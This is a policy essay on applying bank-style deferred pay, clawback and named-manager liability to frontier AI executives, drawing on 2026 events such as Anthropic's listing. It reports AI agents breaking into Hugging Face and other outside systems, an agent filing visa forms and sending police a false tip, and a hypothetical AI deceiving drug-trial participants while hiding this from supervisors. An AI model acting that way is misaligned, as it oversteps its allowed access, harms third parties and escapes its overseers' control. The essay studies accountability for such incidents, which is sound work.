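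The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Buy-outs of variable remuneration* (2016) sets out the rules for banks that replace a new employee's unpaid bonuses from their old bank, under contracts agreed since January 2017. The employee asks the old bank for a statement of those bonuses, and the new bank may not pay more than the stated amount to replace them. The new bank must also tell the old one about the buy-out and allow for later cuts in the contract. If the old bank decides that the employee misbehaved, made a material error, or was responsible for a material failure of risk management, it sends a reduction notice. The new bank must then cut or recover the award by the amount in the notice, unless it has already done so.

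This closes the most obvious way to avoid malus, but it depends on the old bank investigating someone who has left. The new employer keeps any money recovered, so the old bank bears the cost and the risk of a dispute and gets nothing back. A poor year at the old bank is not enough to justify a cut, so a banker who leaves is less exposed to malus than one who stays.

The procedure also works only if both employers are under the UK rules. If a banker moves to a hedge fund or to a bank in New York, the new employer has no duty to act on a reduction notice. The PRA had considered having the old bank keep unpaid awards in force instead. That would have worked wherever the banker went, but it would have preserved awards that no new employer would have replaced. UK banks would also still have had to pay buy-outs when they hired people from firms outside the rules. Small banks are exempt from the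 PRA's buy-out rules, and in 2025 the FCA exempted them from its own.

### Choice of legal home

A company can change which law governs its executives' liability by reincorporating elsewhere, such as in Nevada, without moving its staff. Pay rules are harder to escape this way. The UK's rules cover the British branches of foreign banks, so a bank that moved its head office to New York would still have to apply them to its risk takers in London.

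A bank could also move staff abroad, and that possibility puts pressure on regulators even if few banks do it. Critics of the bonus cap argued that it made London less able to compete with New York, Singapore and Zurich for staff. Regulators gave a similar reason for cutting the deferral period to four years.

The evidence gives this argument limited support. Colonnello and colleagues found that the cap did not generally drive talented executives out of EU banking. The executives it affected most were no more likely to leave voluntarily, and the extra departures were mainly of chief executives at poorly performing banks. UK banks' shares did not gain from the cap's removal either. But banks had offset the cap by raising fixed pay. Executives might be more willing to leave over a penalty that their employer could not offset or insure against.

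Common international standards are meant to stop countries from competing in this way. The Financial Stability Board's 2009 standards set a minimum deferral period of three years, and governments could require more. The UK required longer deferral for almost a decade and has since moved most of the way back to the minimum.

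## What frontier AI leaders can lose today

Bank pay rules do not require frontier AI developers to hold back any of their leaders' pay, because the rules do not cover those companies. The leaders can still lose money when a risk goes wrong, mainly because several own large stakes in the companies they run. The best figures come from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026 and had to publish what its top executives own and earn.

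### What Anthropic's founders own

Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150bn at the offer price of $83 a share, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, held about 240.6 million shares before the listing. Those shares were worth about $20bn at the offer price, while his salary was $700,000.

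Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing for about $280m before costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. Amodei sold 1.4% of his holding. By 25 November the share price had fallen 15% from its first-day close, cutting the value of his remaining shares by about $3.4bn. That is roughly 50 times what the chief executive of Wells Fargo lost in cancelled and recovered pay.

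A stake this large raises what a founder gains from a successful gamble as well as what they lose from a failed one, so it may deter less than its size suggests. Suppose that releasing a model early would raise the share price by 10% if all went well and make the shares worthless if it went badly. A risk-neutral founder would release the model unless the chance of disaster exceeded about 9%. That threshold is the same for a founder with $20bn of shares and one with $20,000, because the possible gain and loss grow in proportion. It is also the same whether the disaster would harm a thousand people or a million.

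The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If they value only what they keep, the pledge reduces their gain and their loss by the same proportion, so the 9% threshold does not change.

Unlike a bank, Anthropic does not run mainly on borrowed money, so its shareholders could absorb a much larger loss before anyone else had to. But they bear the cost of an accident only if the victims can make the company pay. Anthropic told investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. At the end of September, it had about $132bn in cash and short-term investments and about $901bn in long-term commitments, mostly for computing. Victims of a very large accident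 would have to compete with its suppliers for whatever money was left.

### Vesting and the freedom to sell

Most of the founders' wealth no longer depends on keeping their jobs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amodei had 1,717,000 unvested share units at the end of 2025. At the offer price they would be worth about $143m, less than 1% of the value of the shares he owned. Executives who leave normally keep their vested shares, so dismissal would cost Amodei little compared with a fall in the share price.

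Executives who joined later have more of their wealth tied to staying. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 1.86 million share units in February 2026, worth about $155m at the offer price, which vest only if he stays. If the company dismisses him without cause, he gets a year's salary and some extra vesting, Financial Express reported. His older options, which the company valued at about $134m at the end of 2025, could also vest early in a takeover.

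After a listing, insiders usually have to wait before they can sell their shares, but Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* calculated from the prospectus that current and former staff, directors other than the founders, and some other holders could sell up to about 1.6 billion shares within 76 days. Releases of further shares continue into the second half of 2027. These limits exist to protect the share price, and a model's worst effects could easily appear after the limits end.

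Leaders can also sell shares before a company lists. Anthropic bought back shares in June 2025, which added $1.15m to the reported pay of both Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. OpenAI planned to let employees sell shares at an $852bn valuation, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. If harm takes long enough to appear, AI leaders can cash out before it does, as the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers did.

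### Leaders of the other developers

Unusually for a chief executive, OpenAI's Sam Altman received no shares in the company when it restructured in October 2025. A chief executive without shares gains less from a risky release than a founder with billions in shares, but also loses less if the company fails. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, so its terms on clawback, indemnification and insurance are not public. Altman has said that the company will not list before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

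At the other three companies, AI is only part of a larger business. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but the value of any Alphabet shares he holds depends largely on Google's advertising. Mark Zuckerberg's fortune depends mostly on Meta's social networks. SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's xAI before going public in June, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic*. A failed AI project would probably cost these men a smaller share of their wealth than it would cost Anthropic's founders. They would lose much more from an accident large enough to threaten the whole company.

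In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18bn to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised them. The company pays, so Zuckerberg bears the cost through his shares, as every other shareholder does.

### Who could dismiss them

Dismissal is a real threat to an executive only if somebody has both the power and a reason to dismiss them. Hassabis is probably the most exposed of the five, because he works for a parent company he does not control. Zuckerberg is among the least exposed, because his shares carry a majority of Meta's votes. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that in late October a Delaware lawsuit challenged a change to Meta's share structure that was meant to preserve his control. SpaceX's listing also concentrated power in Musk's hands.

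According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A board majority chosen by the trust could therefore dismiss Amodei against the other founders' wishes.

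The trust may have difficulty using that power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that its members look better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do that job, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption for companies controlled by one holder.

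OpenAI's history is a further reason for doubt. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The directors had clear legal authority to dismiss him, but the company could not have operated without its employees, and those who held shares had good reason to want him back because the value of their shares depended on the company's success.

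### Reputation

A leader who has publicly promised caution has more reputation to lose after an accident. On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying the company would not bend to business or political pressure. In September he had called on the whole industry to slow down.

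How much this restrains him depends on whether outsiders could tell he had broken the promise. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. If so, the company could release a model quickly and still argue that it had taken as long as necessary, and most of the evidence against that claim would be inside the company.

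A chief executive can also lose standing with investors, who may punish delay. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A missed target appears in the next quarter's results, while the harm from a hasty release may never happen, so pressure from investors is likely to be more constant than pressure to avoid that harm.

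### Liability under company law

Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta are Delaware companies. Their directors and officers owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, but Delaware allows a company's charter to protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. The charter can also protect officers, but not in lawsuits brought on the company's behalf.

Directors and officers can still be liable for bad faith. Delaware courts have held that this includes making no real attempt to monitor a serious risk, or knowingly ignoring warnings about it. An AI executive who suppressed a report that a model was dangerous might be liable under this test, but one who read the report, discussed it with the board and released the model anyway probably would not be. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should pay for failing to control the bank's exposure to subprime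 mortgages, because upholding the claims would have required judges to second-guess a business risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Those people cannot enforce this duty, because Delaware law allows only shareholders to sue over the balance. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must hold 2% of the shares or $2m worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a model would have to sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law, and would usually sue the company, because an executive is not liable for the company's wrongs merely by being in charge.

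SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that shareholders must own before suing on the company's behalf. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX sought, a 3% stake would be worth more than $50bn.

Securities law is stricter about what executives tell investors. When a company lists in the US, its chief executive, its finance chief and most of its directors must sign the registration statement. If it contains a material falsehood, investors can sue the signatories, who must then show that they made a reasonable investigation. The UK's abandoned presumption of responsibility would have put the burden of proof on executives in the same way. After the listing, the chief executive and finance chief must certify the company's regular reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false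 ones.

These rules give Anthropic's leaders a personal reason to describe the dangers of their models honestly to investors. But an executive who fully discloses a danger and then takes the risk has still complied with the rules. Listing also brought Anthropic under the American clawback rule, which applies only when a company corrects its accounts.

### Who pays under the AI laws

AI laws could fill part of this gap by penalising the people who decide to build or release a dangerous model, but the main ones so far penalise the company instead.

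Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements, with penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

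A fine on the company still costs its shareholders money. The table estimates each fine's cost to an Anthropic founder who owns about 1.4% of the shares. The EU figure is based on Anthropic's reported revenue of $33.2bn for the first nine months of 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), so a fine based on the full year could be larger.

| Law | Who pays | Maximum fine | Founder's share of the cost |
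|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of the model | About $1bn | About $14m |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer | $1m per violation | About $14,000 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | $3m for a repeat violation | About $42,000 |

Even the EU fine would cost each founder only about a twentieth of what they received from selling shares in the listing. The table leaves out the possibility that a penalty would also frighten customers and lower the share price by more than the fine alone would. But the American fines are too small to deter anyone by themselves, and are more useful for putting violations on record.

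Neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor California's SB 53 requires a named executive to certify that a model is safe. SB 53 requires a company's published framework to describe its internal governance, and it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further by asking companies to allocate responsibility for the most serious risks among their managers and boards. This allocation resembles the first step of the UK's senior managers regime, but the code does not provide for fining or banning managers who fail in their responsibilities.

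### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including all five developers discussed here, signed an agreement on controlling advanced AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

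Top executives signed this accord, whereas the EU and Californian rules require no such signature from them. But they signed a promise about future conduct, not a certificate that a particular model had passed particular tests. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so neither the company nor the person who signed faces a legal penalty for breaking it. A company that publicly failed to appoint an auditor might be embarrassed. The auditor's reports could matter more if they prevented executives from later claiming that they had not known about a problem.

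### What the 2026 intrusions cost

AI agents broke into outside computer systems several times in 2026, an early test of all these sources of pressure. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 agents had joined in. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Agents also got into an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

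The companies faced some disruption and legal scrutiny. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating the leading developers, although Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. That claim concerns the models' general capabilities and does not depend on any of these intrusions having happened.

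Investors seem to have treated the intrusions as a minor problem. OpenAI raised about $11bn in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852bn in March, though it had hoped for about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's founders sold nearly $2bn of shares less than four months after the company disclosed its breaches. Both companies might have been valued more highly without the intrusions, but the intrusions clearly did not wipe out their leaders' wealth.

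Both chief executives kept their jobs. Altman was still running OpenAI in September, when he ruled out a 2026 listing because the company was concentrating on safety. The delay has a cost for anyone waiting to sell shares on a public market. Amodei led Anthropic through its listing in November. It is too early to rule out personal penalties, since British regulators took five years to fine TSB's chief information officer.

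The existing laws fit these events poorly. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurt nobody may not count. US computer crime law can send individuals to prison, but generally only if they intentionally accessed a system without permission. An executive who approved a careless test did not necessarily intend the agents to attack anyone.

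## Deferred pay and clawback at an AI company

Deferring new pay would affect only a small part of what Anthropic's founders own. Financial Express puts the share units and options that Anthropic granted Dario Amodei in 2025 at about $13.3m. A rule like the UK's would have deferred just under $8m of that, but he already owned shares worth about $20bn at the listing price.

Making him wait longer to sell the $20bn in shares would not change much either. He sold very few of his shares in the listing, and he gains from any risk that raises their price. A wait would stop a leader from selling before harm appears, but deterring more than that would require cancelling the shares after a safety failure.

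A company can write such a condition into new awards, which would matter for executives who joined recently and have much of their wealth unvested. But it could not add one to shares that founders already own without the founders' consent. Founders could volunteer to place some of their shares in escrow, or a law could require anyone who runs a frontier developer to do so. If the company cancelled forfeited shares, the remaining shareholders would profit because each of their shares would be worth slightly more. Transferring the forfeited shares to a fund for victims would avoid this.

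Forfeiture would take money from Anthropic's founders but not control, because their votes come from a separate share with no economic rights. According to IBTimes Australia, that arrangement starts to wind down only if, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds the share. A founder who cares more about directing the technology than about money might not be very afraid of losing shares.

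### Existing pay terms

Proposals to tie AI executives' pay to safety are hard to find. Amodei's 2025 share units reward him for staying and for the company going public. They vest in quarterly instalments from February 2026, and Financial Express reports that they also depended on the company's listing taking effect.

In 2024 a news report revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to accept secrecy and non-disparagement terms or risk losing all their vested equity. The Hindu's *OpenAI's Sam Altman apologises for employee exit conditions* reported Altman as saying that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and was changing the paperwork. A contract can evidently put vested equity at risk, but using that threat to silence people who leave makes it harder to discover the failures that a safety condition on pay is supposed to punish.

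The closest working example is at Microsoft and concerns computer security. In 2024, after hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft said part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with its security plans. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus that year, and the board cut it by about $5.5m. His total pay still rose to $79.1m, mostly in shares.

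### How much forfeiture would deter

Suppose an AI leader has $20bn of shares in escrow. Releasing a new model now would raise their value to $25bn, but with probability *p* it would lead to a serious incident, and the leader would lose all the shares. A risk-neutral leader compares (1 − *p*) × $25bn with a certain $20bn, and holds the model back only if *p* is greater than 20%.

Suppose the incident would cost other people $1tn. A 2% chance of it costs them $20bn on average, as much as the leader's original stake. The leader still gains $4.5bn on average from the release.

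Society might accept a 2% risk too, because customers and other shareholders would benefit from the model. If the leader owned 1.4% of the company, a personal gain of $5bn would imply a gain of about $360bn for all shareholders combined, although some of that might come at competitors' expense. But the threshold again doesn't depend on the size of the harm. The leader would still release the model at a 19% risk, at an average cost to others of $190bn.

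To deter this leader at a 2% chance, the loss would have to exceed $250bn, ten times what the leader has. Reducing the gain could also work. With $20bn at stake, the leader would hold the model back at 2% if releasing it added less than about $0.4bn. In Thanassoulis and Tanaka's model, too, clawback worked only alongside a limit on how steeply pay rose with success. But such a limit is hard to impose on a founder whose gain comes from owning shares. Making the founder sell half of them would halve both the gain and the loss, leaving the threshold at 20%.

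The example is too pessimistic in one respect, since someone with $20bn would probably fear losing it more than they would value another $5bn. Economists often model this by assuming that each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. On that assumption, if the leader also had $280m in cash, roughly what each Anthropic founder received in the listing, the threshold would fall from 20% to about 5%.

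Forfeiture matters when the company survives the incident, but adds nothing if the incident would have made the shares worthless anyway. Suppose the incident would cut the share price by 20%, from its new high back to where it started. Without forfeiture, the leader could not end up worse off by releasing the model, even if an incident were certain. Forfeiture would restore the 20% threshold if the leader expected to lose the shares. If the leader saw only a 50% chance of losing them, and would otherwise keep the full $25bn, the threshold would be 40%.

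### What could trigger the loss

Events that appear in a bank's accounts, such as a loan loss or a restatement, can trigger its pay rules. An AI agent can break into another organisation's computers without affecting its developer's accounts, so a pay rule for an AI company would need other kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Could an outsider verify it? | How a company could manipulate it | Could it stay hidden? |
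|---|---|---|---|
| Breached safety commitment | Only if the commitment is precise | Make vague promises, or change them first | Yes, if it concerns internal work |
| Concealed test result | Yes, with access to internal records | Run fewer or weaker tests | Yes, unless an insider or evaluator speaks up |
| Unauthorised intrusion | Often, from the victim's records | Dispute what counts as unauthorised | Yes, if the victim notices nothing |
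| Serious incident report | Yes, once the company files it | Classify the incident as minor | Yes, by not filing |

An AI company could tie deferred pay and clawback to the safety commitments it has published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents in which twelve developers explained how they would manage severe risks. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its competitors would have scored 54%, three times the median. Many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. By July 2026 the five largest American developers had published fuller versions, but some still lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision authority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

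The Institute also urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. If breaking a commitment triggered a loss of pay, a company could change the trigger by rewriting the commitment, and leaders who stood to lose billions over a broken promise would have a new reason to promise less. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to hold published frameworks to minimum standards. That would make the frameworks safer to use in a pay rule, because a company could not lower its commitments below the minimum.

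Concealing a test result is the closest equivalent to a restatement as a trigger for clawback, because both target misreporting instead of bad luck. It has the same gap, since a leader who honestly reported an alarming result and released the model anyway would keep the shares. Leaders could also skip the test so that they had nothing to conceal. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry which found that its governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge. The trigger would therefore have to cover skipping a required test as well as hiding its result.

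Intrusions seem easier to establish because the victim has its own evidence, though victims do not always notice them. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system had flagged the tip as spam, and the incomplete applications did not proceed. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic told the governments involved months after the events, apparently because it had only recently found them in its logs.

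OpenAI faces a more serious allegation. According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), independent researchers found further incidents involving its agents that they say the company knew about and kept quiet. Intrusions also vary widely in severity. A rule that took $25bn over a failed visa form would be absurd, so someone would have to judge how severe each intrusion was, and the company would dispute that judgment.

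The worst trigger for a pay cut is the filing of an incident report. After the visa and police incidents, the White House ordered developers to immediately disclose any rogue-agent incident they know about. Cutting leaders' pay for each disclosure would give them a reason not to look for incidents, much as clawback may discourage bank staff from reporting problems.

A better rule would take much more from the leader for a hidden incident than for a reported one. Suppose a reported incident costs the leader 5% of the $25bn in escrow, or $1.25bn, and a hidden one costs all of it if someone finds out. The leader would do better to report whenever the chance of discovery was above 5%. However, this rule would do less to deter the incident itself, because a leader who reported it would keep 95% of the shares.

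### Who would decide

A board would know the most but might be the least willing to act. Silicon Valley Bank's pay committee spared executives because it feared they would leave, and an AI company depends at least as heavily on a few people. Anthropic's board is better placed than most because an independent trust chooses most of its members, but the board would still have to take billions of dollars from colleagues.

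A regulator would be more independent, but the US has no regulator with this job. ARI reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified, and unspecified criteria are a poor basis for taking someone's property. In September, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send in government auditors. Reuters, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, could not establish what would count as reasonable, and President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules. The Swiss court ruling on Credit Suisse's bonuses suggests that such a law would also need to mention pay explicitly.

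Outside evaluators could come sooner. In September Anthropic promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company to report incidents and track safety practices, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, would make this compulsory and give the evaluators "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. With that access, evaluators could check the logs and see which tests the company had skipped. They would be most useful if they established the facts and a formula fixed in advance set how much pay an executive lost, so that nobody had to decide how lenient to be with a colleague.

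The evaluators need the right incentives as well. An evaluator who owned shares in the company would lose money by reporting something that frightened investors. The forum post *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* proposes a way to avoid this. One reader objected that young companies pay in shares because they are short of cash, but Anthropic is hardly short of cash now.

Some proposals would give companies legal protection in return for accepting outside scrutiny. Ball (2025) suggests that government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. A developer that opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Kierans and colleagues think that an approach like the US law capping nuclear operators' liability could encourage AI companies to adopt strict standards. Certification might produce better evidence for a pay rule, but the legal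 protection would leave shareholders, including the company's leaders, with less to lose if a certified company's models caused harm.

### When nobody can collect

A penalty imposed after the harm requires a working court, a defendant who can pay and a surviving claimant. The commentator thezvi, comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, noted that the two would "perform identically" if AI killed everyone, and forfeiting the shares would make no difference in that case either.

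Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that a company's liability is in effect capped at what it can pay. A disaster well short of extinction could exceed that cap. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125bn of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the US an estimated $16tn, more than even the most valuable developer could pay. Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers cover whatever the responsible one cannot, with riskier companies paying more. Leaders would then have money at stake in their competitors' safety as well as their own.

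Friedman would normally make a company exhaust its own resources first, so that it doesn't rely on its rivals to pay. He allows for exceptions, because bankrupting a developer could disrupt its safety research or let less careful buyers acquire its technology. A pay rule would face a similar difficulty, because taking everything from the people who understand a failed system might drive them out just when the company needed them to contain it. No group of companies, however large, can pay damages once the legal system has collapsed.

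A leader already has a strong reason to avoid such a catastrophe, since it would probably kill or ruin them too. A pay rule for the worst cases is needed only if that reason is not enough, and it may not be, partly because of competition. Friedman quotes Elon Musk saying that he held back on AI and robots until he concluded that they were coming whether or not he took part.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 2% chance of killing everyone, and if the leader waits, a rival will release a similar model with a 1.8% chance of doing so. Waiting then lowers the leader's own chance of dying by only 0.2 percentage points, and gives up the $5bn. A penalty that the leader could expect to pay while everyone was still alive might change that decision, especially if the rival faced it too.

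### Penalties for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has the most developed proposal of this kind, though it covers damages against companies rather than executives' pay. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues that because nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, courts should charge companies for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it, using punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims.

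In his example, an AI system that runs a drug trial deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10m in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn on average. That risk has an expected cost of $2bn, so each participant receives $20m in punitive damages as well as compensation.

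American law is an obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation, which here would be 200 times. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's forum summary of the argument, adds that no precedent bases such damages on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislation is a likelier route than the courts, and it would let companies know the rules in advance.

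The jury would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was. Weil replies that any safety rule depends on a similar estimate, if only implicitly, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it could see how the system had failed. That is a fair point, but any error in the jury's estimate would change the damages in proportion. If the jury put the chance at 2% instead of 0.2%, the damages would rise from $2bn to $20bn. Each side in a trial could also find a respectable expert to support the figure it wanted. Friedman cites a survey of AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an AI-caused extinction at 5%, while a tenth put it at 25% or more.

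Leaders would also bear only a small share of damages against the company. A founder with 1.4% of the shares would bear about $28m of the award. A pay rule could penalize the leader directly for near misses. Suppose the release in the worked example has a 2% chance of wiping out the $25bn and a separate 30% chance of a near miss that leaves the share price unharmed. Before any penalty for a near miss, the release is worth $4.5bn to the leader on average. The expected penalty would exceed that gain if the leader had to forfeit more than $15bn after a near miss, and the leader has enough shares to cover it.

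Smaller penalties could still make the release safer. Suppose a six-week delay to fix security problems would cost the leader $0.5bn and cut the chance of a near miss from 30% to 10%. If each near miss cost the leader $5bn, the delay would save $1bn on average, so the leader would accept it.

This depends on near misses being common enough. If the chance of one were below 18%, even forfeiting the full $25bn would not stop the release. The same would be true at 30% if the leader expected to hide half of them. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if warning accidents are rare, and suggests requiring insurance that becomes more expensive as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. The developer would then pay for risk before anything had gone wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise predicts that insurers would enforce minimum precautions at companies whose managers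 probably favour short-term revenue. But an insurer cannot lose more than its capital, so it has little reason to charge for damage beyond that, and it may refuse to cover a catastrophe.

Readers of Weil's forum post also objected that companies might eliminate the small accidents without making the large ones less likely. For example, a developer could train a model not to commit minor intrusions without changing whatever would make it dangerous if it had more power. Weil agrees this is a real danger, and would award punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. That is sensible in principle, but the jury would have to decide another technical question on which experts will disagree.

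Penalising a leader for breaching a safeguard doesn't require waiting for an accident. Suppose skipping a required test would gain the leader $5bn, and an evaluator inside the company would catch it 80% of the time. The threat of forfeiting more than $6.25bn would outweigh the gain, however small the chance of catastrophe, because the leader controls whether the breach happens. That sum is far more achievable than the $250bn in the original example. But the penalty works only for safeguards that somebody has thought to require, so a leader could pass every required test, keep all the shares and still release a dangerous model. Weil argues that no set of rules could guarantee the safety of highly capable AI, because nobody yet knows how to build it safely.

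## Named responsibility and personal liability for AI executives

An Anthropic founder who lost their shares would still be in charge. A ten-year ban from the industry would stop Dario Amodei from directing the technology, but it would cost him only about $7m in salary, at $700,000 a year, which is trivial beside $20bn of shares. A founder who cares more about directing the technology than about money would fear the ban more. Almost anyone would find prison worse than either. To use these penalties fairly, a court or regulator has to know who was in charge of what. In UK banks, the senior managers regime (SMCR) settles that in advance.

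### A responsibility map for an AI developer

The table illustrates how a developer might divide responsibility. No government has proposed this division, and job titles vary between companies. Several of the steps come from the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US states that lists what a court should consider when deciding whether an AI model is defective.

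| Area | Who would answer for it | What reasonable steps might include |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Head of research | Set limits in advance on what the model can reach, monitor the run, stop it if the model passes a limit, and test again after a large gain in ability |
| Containment of tests | Head of testing systems | Get evidence that the environment is sealed, watch the agents while they run, and make sure someone can shut them down in time |
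| Model release | Chief executive | Give testers enough time and independence, read the unfavourable results, and record the reasons for releasing a model despite a known risk |
| Security | Head of information security | Protect the trained model from theft, limit access to it, and fix known weaknesses |
| Incident reporting | Head of risk or chief lawyer | Search the logs for incidents, report them by a fixed deadline, and protect staff who raise concerns |

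The chief executive answers for the decision to release a model because commercial pressure is likely to be greatest at that point. A head of safety who answered for the release but could not stop it would be blamed for someone else's decision.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why the boundaries between executives' responsibilities need care. OpenAI attributed it mainly to a research model that it used only internally, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), so a manager responsible only for public releases would not have been answerable. METR investigated the attack as a cyber evaluation, but an account reported in Keith's *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (2026) places it in a training run between May and July. The head of research could therefore call it a containment failure, and the head of testing systems could reply that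 it happened during training. To keep them from shifting responsibility this way, whoever answers for containment should cover every environment in which an agent can act, whatever the environment's purpose.

Anthropic's three intrusions came from test environments that nobody had sealed off from the internet. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that the company blamed "a misunderstanding". A bank regulator would probably ask what the responsible manager had done to check that the environments were sealed. An AI manager who accepted a colleague's word that a test had no internet connection would be in much the same position as TSB's chief information officer, who accepted the word of his bank's supplier.

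### What banks have that AI developers lack

A British bank cannot take deposits without permission, so regulators can require it to name its senior managers as a condition of doing business. No government licenses frontier AI developers in this way. The columnist Ezra Klein, quoted by Les Leopold in Common Dreams, complained that OpenAI would need permits to put solar panels over its car park but not to begin building superintelligence.

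US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill would create a federal registry, which Senator Warner's office (2026) describes as a list of trusted agents that consumers could use with online services. A company would not need to be on the list to train a frontier model.

Supervision is further along than licensing. The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models, but only with the developers' agreement. New York's RAISE Act creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator, but the office will not approve or ban executives. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit might see more than any of these bodies, but they could not punish anyone.

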